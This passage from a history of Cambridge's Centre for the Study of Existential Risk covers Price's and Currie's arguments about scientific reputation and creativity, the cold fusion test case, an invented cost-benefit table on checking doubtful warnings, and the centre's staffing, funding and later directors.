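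The organisers left open whether the room would be a physical place, a regular meeting or a set of rules. They also did not settle who would decide which mavericks to admit, and whoever decided would face the original problem of telling useful outsiders from people who are simply wrong. Price did not include the room in his recommendations five years later.

### Currie's case for a more creative science

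At the workshop, Adrian Currie, the strand's researcher, presented *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, in which he asked why so few scientists look for unusual ideas at all. His argument was broader than Price's, which concerned how scientists treat unpopular claims that somebody has already made.

He defines scientists' creativity by how likely they are to try solutions far from their prior expectations. In a "cold" search, scientists methodically try the options closest to what they expect to work. In a "hot" search, they jump to distant ones. For example, someone who sees the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 will probably guess that 9 comes next, but a hot searcher might try 11, which would be correct if the rule were "one, followed by the odd prime numbers".

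A scientific community is creative if its members are together likely to explore a wide range of solutions. The members need not be creative individually, because cautious groups that start from very different assumptions can explore just as widely. How much scientists communicate also affects the range they explore. Currie cites a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman in which scientists choose between two methods without knowing which is better. If everyone sees everyone else's early results, an unlucky run can lead the whole community to abandon the better method. If they see fewer of each other's results, some are likely to keep testing it.

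Building on a historical argument by the philosopher Kyle Stanford, Currie believes that modern institutions favour cold searches. As science became a profession, scientists came to depend on the approval of their peers. Competitive funding after the Second World War gave those peers more power and favoured projects with goals fixed in advance. In large laboratories, a director who pursues a strange idea also risks the careers of junior staff. The shortage of jobs adds to the pressure. Only three or four in every hundred British doctoral students will get a permanent university post, according to a *Nature* editorial that Currie cites.

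This may suit much of science, and Currie does not want every field to become more adventurous. He argues that existential risk is different because the events are unprecedented and nobody has a complete list of the possible causes. The systems involved also interact in ways that are hard to isolate. For example, an extreme solar flare could destroy satellites, and the damage would then spread between trade, transport and communications. He calls a field "well adapted" when its incentives encourage the kind of research its problems require, and by this standard science is badly adapted to existential risk.

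His remedies are tentative, and he leaves the choice of reforms to later work. He points to American grants for exploratory research, to journals such as *PLOS ONE* that publish any methodologically sound result, and to trials of new ways to allocate funding. He also suggests that researchers learn from palaeontologists, who combine many methods and speculate freely because they have so little evidence. Any reform would be an experiment on scientists' livelihoods, so he wants safety nets for those who take part.

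Currie argues plausibly that scientists have strong reasons to be cautious, but he does not measure how cautious they are, and he describes his list of causes as speculative. He acknowledges that his definition does not clearly distinguish a creative search from a chaotic one. A community that chose its hypotheses at random would score well. He warns that a young field will often be wrong in public, which could lead governments to overreact or to stop listening.

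### Cold fusion as a test case

Price tested the argument on cold fusion, which he had followed since 2011. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had detected more heat than any chemical process could explain in palladium loaded with deuterium, a form of hydrogen. They attributed the heat to nuclear reactions near room temperature. Many laboratories failed to repeat the result, and most physicists came to regard the subject as pseudoscience. Price saw this rejection as a possible false negative, in which scientists might miss a source of clean energy rather than a danger.

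In 2015 Price was optimistic about Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who claimed to have built a working cold fusion reactor. Swedish and Italian physicists had tested Rossi's devices twice and reported large amounts of unexplained heat. Experimenters in Russia and China reported similar results. Rossi had a US patent and a respected American backer, Tom Darden, and a larger reactor was reportedly running well in a trial in Florida. Price did not consider this conclusive, but he suspected that cold fusion would soon be mainstream.

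The Florida trial ended in spring 2016 with a strongly positive report from its appointed assessor. Darden's company, Industrial Heat, was unconvinced and refused to pay Rossi a success fee of $89 million. Rossi sued, then withdrew the case in 2017 as part of an out-of-court settlement. Price attended a demonstration in Stockholm that November and left without much confidence in Rossi's device. By 2019 he accepted that there was evidence of dishonesty in Rossi's dealings with Industrial Heat.

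He had also bet several critics, at long odds, that within three years either Rossi or a second company, Brillouin Energy, would produce fairly convincing evidence of a working device. In March 2019 he still thought Brillouin had probably succeeded. A few months later three judges, all physicists, decided against him on both Rossi and Brillouin. Google had meanwhile funded a search for cold fusion at several universities, at a reported cost of $10 million. The researchers found no sign of it, although they said they had not managed to create the conditions in which it was supposed to occur.

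Price drew two conclusions in 2022. The first was that cold fusion had always been worth investigating, whether or not it exists. He thought it deserved serious attention if it had at least a 5 per cent chance of being real, and there is reasonable support for the view that it did. Six of the 18 experts who reviewed the field for the US Department of Energy in 2004 found the evidence for nuclear reactions at least somewhat convincing. The Google team gave much the same reason as Price for investigating, and the judges of his bets were more open to this weaker claim than some of his opponents.

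Price's second conclusion, that cold fusion is probably real, is much harder to defend. He gave at least 80 per cent credence to claims by Clean Planet, a Japanese company, that its devices produced heat no chemical process could explain. At its October 2021 workshop on the subject, a US energy research agency acknowledged that there was still no widely accepted experiment that others could repeat on demand. Price had already been too hopeful about Rossi and Brillouin, and Google's failure should have made him more cautious. His record suggests that someone who sets out to give a neglected idea a fair hearing can end up believing it too readily.

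Price's recommendations don't depend on cold fusion being real. He wants wider use of the "High stakes/low bar" principle. He also wants scientists to understand how reputation traps work and to avoid words such as "crank" and "crackpot", which attack people's standing without answering their arguments. He asks for more humility towards observers who know the evidence better. In a later piece closer to the strand's purpose, Price (2023) criticised an article for dismissing existential risk from AI as "a purely hypothetical risk".

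### When doubtful warnings are worth checking

Most fringe claims are wrong, and scientists have limited time. If they investigated every one, they would neglect better-supported dangers. Price replied that investigating a false claim wastes some time and money, while missing a real danger could be catastrophic. His critics accepted this principle but objected that cold fusion was too unlikely for it to apply.

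An invented example shows how much the numbers matter. Suppose scientists receive 1,000 doubtful warnings, each warning costs £1 million to check, and checking a real danger always leads to action that prevents £10 billion of damage.

| Assumption | Cost of checks | Cost of false alarms | Expected saving | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 warning in 1,000 is real | £1 billion | None | £10 billion | Gain of £9 billion |
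| 1 warning in 100,000 is real | £1 billion | None | £0.1 billion | Loss of £0.9 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 is real, but 50 false warnings pass the check and each leads to £200 million of needless restrictions | £1 billion | £10 billion | £10 billion | Loss of £1 billion |

Without false alarms, the break-even point for checking is one real warning in 10,000. The last row matters because Price assumed that false positives do little harm. That assumption is fair for a laboratory test of cold fusion but less so for a warning that leads a government to ban a useful technology. *Democratising Risk* calls this danger "response risk" and cautions that existential risk researchers could recommend measures that do more harm than good.

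The calculation also becomes unreliable when the possible loss is human extinction, because small probabilities of enormous losses are hard to evaluate, a difficulty that also arises in the evaluation strand. Scientists who can check only ten of the thousand warnings must still choose which ones. Reputation is an easy way to choose, but it may be a poor one for unprecedented dangers. Neither Price nor Currie estimates how often disreputable warnings turn out to be right, so we cannot tell from their arguments which row of the table is closest to reality.

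## The directors, the project manager and the postdoctoral researchers

### How Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh divided the work

Huw Price wrote about scientific reputation while helping to run the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He was its academic director, funded for half his time, and spent the rest in Cambridge's philosophy faculty, where he held the Bertrand Russell chair.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the executive director, was the only one of the two directors who worked for the centre full-time. He came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which also studied existential risk. He had run research programmes there on emerging technologies and on modelling catastrophes, according to OpenMind's *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*. He began working for Cambridge in April 2015, according to *Existential Risk*, the university's case study for a national research assessment. But CSER announced only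 that autumn that he had left Oxford to work full-time, so he may have worked for both universities in the meantime.

Ó hÉigeartaigh handled recruitment, grant applications and partnerships. By summer 2016 CSER was working with Cambridge groups in synthetic biology, food security, machine learning and international law, and had begun talks with the British government and the United Nations. According to AI: Futures and Responsibility's *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Ph.D*, he also helped establish the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a separate centre for AI research. In the *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* he apologised to the effective altruism community, which tries to work out how to do the most good, for telling it so little during an exceptionally busy year.

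### The "biggest bottleneck"

In autumn 2015 CSER advertised for an academic project manager to coordinate the strands and explain their research to funders, policymakers and companies. The manager would also help to win grants and plan the centre's research, media work and policy work. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had complained in June of a very heavy workload with minimal support, called the post CSER's "biggest bottleneck". The centre had hired three researchers and hoped to have nine or ten within a year, and somebody had to connect projects in subjects as different as ethics and the regulation of biotechnology.

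Catherine Rhodes took the post in January 2016. According to CSER, she had earned a doctorate at the Bradford Disarmament Research Centre, where she worked on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention, and then spent seven years at a Manchester institute for science and ethics. She continued to study biological risk alongside her management duties.

Yet that summer Ó hÉigeartaigh was again hoping to recruit an academic project manager, in addition to Rhodes. CSER described almost the same duties as before, but added that the manager would act as an ambassador for the centre. Haydn Belfield answered the advertisement and got the job, as he recalls in CSER's *Meet researcher Haydn Belfield*. He started in January 2017, according to the University of Oxford's *Haydn Belfield*.

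Belfield had worked for several Labour members of parliament and for an Oxford research group on global priorities. He had no doctorate, although CSER described the job as a postdoctoral role. CSER had said in 2015 that it would accept equivalent experience from policy or industry, and for this post it wanted someone who knew about policy and fundraising. *Haydn Belfield*, a staff page from CRASSH, the Cambridge humanities centre that housed CSER, gives his title as "Academic Project Administrator" up to June 2018. The two titles probably differ only in wording, since Belfield calls himself manager for the whole period.

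His job extended well beyond administration. In June 2018 he and Shahar Avin, one of the researchers, met donors and collaborators in San Francisco, according to CSER (2018). From 2019 he was CSER's link with a group of British parliamentarians concerned with future generations. The University of Cambridge credits CSER researchers with creating this group, while the CSER report credits Cambridge students whom the researchers had mentored. The CSER account is safer to rely on, because the university was trying to demonstrate influence to assessors.

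### Money for research but not for running the centre

By summer 2016 Ó hÉigeartaigh considered CSER "heavily ops-constrained", meaning it had too few people to manage projects, raise money, handle communications and do administration. Most of its grants could not be used to hire for these roles. Meanwhile, by his count, the centre had grown from one researcher to eight in a year, and it was preparing or supporting seven workshops and conferences for the last four months of 2016.

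The Templeton grant seems to have been a partial exception, because CSER advertised the first manager's post as one of four for the programme. Combining management with research may have made the post easier to charge to a research grant. It also left the manager less time to manage, which could explain why CSER needed a second manager so soon.

The shortage eased in late 2018, when CSER appointed Clare Arnstein as research project administrator and recruited an additional academic programme manager. The manager's post was more senior, with a central part in leading the research team, according to CSER's *Academic Programme Manager, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. CSER did not name the new manager, who may have been SJ Beard. An undated staff list, CSaP's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, gives Beard that title.

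### The spring 2015 round

CSER's first recruitment round let applicants propose their own research topics. In *One week left for CSER researcher applications*, Sean OH (Ó hÉigeartaigh) and Ryan (2015) asked each applicant for a research proposal of no more than 1,500 words by 24 April. The notice suggested three topics, but CSER would consider others, and its main criterion was how well the candidate and the proposal suited its broad aims.

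Ó hÉigeartaigh described his search in the discussion below the notice. He used academic job boards, wrote to the ten to twenty leading departments in each of the most relevant fields, and asked other existential risk organisations to spread the word. He also asked specialists who had no connection with existential risk for recommendations, then did the same with the people they recommended. One chain of recommendations began with Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, and led to an Australian centre for biosecurity research whose director Ó hÉigeartaigh had never heard of. Bonnie Wintle came from that centre, so she was almost certainly the applicant he found there.

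He thought the ten best applicants had come in roughly equal numbers from the existential risk community, from job boards and departmental emails, and from the specialist networks. He believed that everyone CSER hired was new to existential risk. The numbers are too small to show that the panel preferred newcomers. If three of the ten came from the community, a panel drawing three names at random would have picked none of them about 29 per cent of the time. But the result does show that CSER could attract good researchers from outside the small circle of people who already shared its concerns, which was one of its founders' aims.

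The search took so much work that Ó hÉigeartaigh doubted he would have time to repeat it. One reader asked whether the field needed money or talented people more. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought there was too little evidence to say, but suspected that many of the people it needed were finishing doctorates elsewhere and had not yet joined it.

CSER hired three researchers out of a possible four. Avin, a philosopher of science, came from Google in September 2015. Yang Liu, a specialist in logic and decision theory, came from Columbia University a month later. CSER expected the third, Wintle, in February 2016. Wintle had helped develop automated horizon-scanning tools with funding from an American intelligence research agency.

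This round was so open that Avin was still working out several possible projects a month after he arrived. He later led the classification of global catastrophic risks and was joint lead author of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how attackers might exploit AI. He also reviewed the case for awarding research grants by lottery, a subject close to the culture of science strand, according to CSER (2019).

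### The autumn 2015 round

The second round was much more specific, with three posts in named strands (evaluation, the culture of science, and responsible innovation) and a fourth for the project manager. Applications closed on 12 November 2015, and CSER wanted people to start in January or as soon as possible afterwards. Ó hÉigeartaigh asked effective altruists to pass on the advertisement because his team was still small.

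Rhodes arrived in January 2016, Beard in April and Adrian Currie in June. Julius Weitzdörfer, a lawyer who studied disasters, had also joined by the summer. The table combines the university's employment records with CSER's announcements. In the last column, "Confirmed" means a named source attributes the researcher's funding to Templeton, and "Advertised" means CSER offered the post as part of the Templeton-funded programme.

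| Name | Field | Start | Strand or role | Templeton funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shahar Avin | Philosophy of science | September 2015 | Classification of risks; no known strand | Not confirmed |
| Yang Liu | Logic and decision theory | October 2015 | Decision theory for AI; perhaps not a strand | Not confirmed |
| Catherine Rhodes | International relations, biological risk | January 2016 | Academic project manager | Advertised |
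| Bonnie Wintle | Foresight and expert judgement | February 2016 (planned) | Horizon-scanning | Not confirmed |
| SJ (Simon) Beard | Moral philosophy | April 2016 | Evaluation | Advertised |
| Adrian Currie | Philosophy of science | June 2016 | Culture of science | Confirmed |
| Julius Weitzdörfer | Law | By August 2016 | Law and governance; perhaps responsible innovation | Not confirmed |
| Haydn Belfield | Politics and policy | January 2017 | Academic project manager | Not confirmed |
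| Luke Kemp | International relations | Late 2018 | Horizon-scanning | Advertised, but for a period after the grant's listed end |

CRASSH confirms Currie's funding in an interview with him. The funding of the three people from the spring round is less certain, because CSER recruited them for its earlier two-year project. Wintle and Liu worked on subjects that the Templeton programme also covered, so their salaries may have come from either grant or from both.

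### Who worked on responsible innovation?

CSER advertised a responsible innovation post in October 2015 and again in August 2019, and it's unclear whether anyone held it in between. In his summer 2016 update, Ó hÉigeartaigh named a postdoctoral researcher for each of the other three strands but none for responsible innovation. In spring 2019, CSER introduced two new postdoctoral researchers, neither for this strand.

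Ó hÉigeartaigh later counted responsible innovation among the areas that the grant's five researchers covered, which is some evidence that the post was filled. Weitzdörfer is the most likely of the five to have filled it. He arrived at about the right time, and CSER had asked for someone to study forms of regulation and had listed governance as a relevant discipline. But Ó hÉigeartaigh listed Weitzdörfer's work on disaster law and risky technologies as a separate research area.

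Unlike the evaluation strand, which had Beard, this strand probably had no researcher of its own. The two project managers did much of its work, including two chapters of Rhodes's 2024 book. That was a sensible use of their expertise, but CSER had hired both partly to relieve a shortage of managers.

### Departures, replacements and the extra two years

Currie left for a lectureship at the University of Exeter at the end of August 2018, a month before the grant's listed end. He had argued that a shortage of secure jobs makes scientists cautious, and CSER could offer him only a fixed-term post. Before joining, he had worried most about working across so many disciplines, but he told CRASSH as he left that there was plenty of room for such work with the right people and organisation. He may have held back complaints in a farewell interview, but he continued to collaborate with CSER, and his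 next project in Cambridge, on creativity in the sciences, also had Templeton funding.

CSER does not seem to have replaced him directly. Sam Weiss Evans, a visiting professor from Tufts University, planned a workshop on the culture of science for summer 2019, and Lalitha Sundaram later co-wrote the strand's chapter in the retrospective with Currie.

Kemp, who had studied climate negotiations and worked as an economics consultant, joined in late 2018 to continue the horizon-scanning strand that Wintle had started. Applications for his post had closed on 16 September, two weeks before the grant's listed end, but the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) offered funding for it until 31 August 2020. In August 2019 CSER offered 12 months' funding for the responsible innovation post, which would have lasted until roughly the same date.

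In 2016 Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned that all of CSER's funding would end in September 2018 without new grants. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's public record still lists that month as the end of the programme's grant, so the source of the money after that date is uncertain. CSER had probably not spent the whole grant, and the foundation let it use the remainder, as funders often do. The grant began in October 2015, but Beard's salary started six months later and Currie's eight months later, and the responsible innovation post may have been vacant for years.

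CSER could instead have found new money, since in late 2018 it reported continued success in raising funds for its "next stage". The grant for the programme's successor cannot have paid for Kemp's first year, because it began only in December 2019.

### Rhodes as director and the successor project

Rhodes was executive director from 2019 to 2021. CSER lists her as a project manager for the three years before that, but according to her 2024 book, she managed the programme until 2020. She may have kept responsibility for it during her first year as director.

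Ó hÉigeartaigh became programme director of AI: Futures and Responsibility, a Cambridge research programme, and later returned to lead CSER as interim director. When a new director took over in July 2023, he stayed at the centre to focus on AI governance and safety, according to CSER (2023).

The successor project, *A Science of Global Risk*, ran from 1 December 2019 to 30 November 2022 with Rees as director, according to the Templeton World Charity Foundation. The foundation gave it $1,606,435 (*Explore the projects we've funded*), about 59 per cent of what it had given the first programme.

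The project had three strands. Researchers in the first developed tools to forecast global risks and model the connections between them. According to CSER, the second was for designing practical policies with the people who would use them, and the third was for building a wider community of such users. Evaluation and the culture of science were no longer separate strands.

The first appointments reflected the change. Lara Mani, a geoscientist who had developed video games to explain volcanic risk, studied which ways of communicating global risks were effective. Clarissa Rios Rojas, a molecular biologist with experience at a Geneva security institute, worked on public policy. Catherine Richards, an engineer, became a part-time research assistant to Rees, according to CSER (2020). None of the three was a philosopher, and Ó hÉigeartaigh had predicted in 2016 that later grants would bring in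 more scientists. He had also named communications among the areas where CSER most needed staff.

### CSER in 2025 and 2026

Since 2023 CSER has been part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, together with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and a centre for human-inspired AI. That year, a grant from the Future of Life Institute, an American charity concerned with extreme risks, enabled CSER to offer its next director a five-year post, according to the charity's *University of Cambridge*.

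Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University, became CSER's director in July 2023 but was preparing to return to Columbia by late 2024. CSER then advertised for a director for an initial one-year term. It hoped to make the position permanent if its new master's degree succeeded, as it explained in *Director (Fixed term)* (2024).

S.M. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki who studies nuclear war, became director in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*. She was still director in May 2026, when Cambridge helped launch an open course on nuclear weapons, according to the University of Cambridge's *Articles about 'S.M Amadae'* (2026).

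The master's degree, an MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, began in autumn 2025. It lasts one year and covers AI, nuclear risks, pandemics and disasters, according to the University of Cambridge's *Teaching Associate (Fixed Term)*. Graduates can apply for a doctorate in a relevant faculty. CSER began as a research centre that recruited people trained in other fields, and it now also trains some people itself.

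Teaching has also changed the jobs on offer. In its 2026 advertisement *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience (Fixed Term)*, the University of Cambridge sought another assistant professor, to start by September, who would do research at CSER and help to teach and examine the degree. The new teaching posts are still temporary, as the titles of both advertisements indicate.
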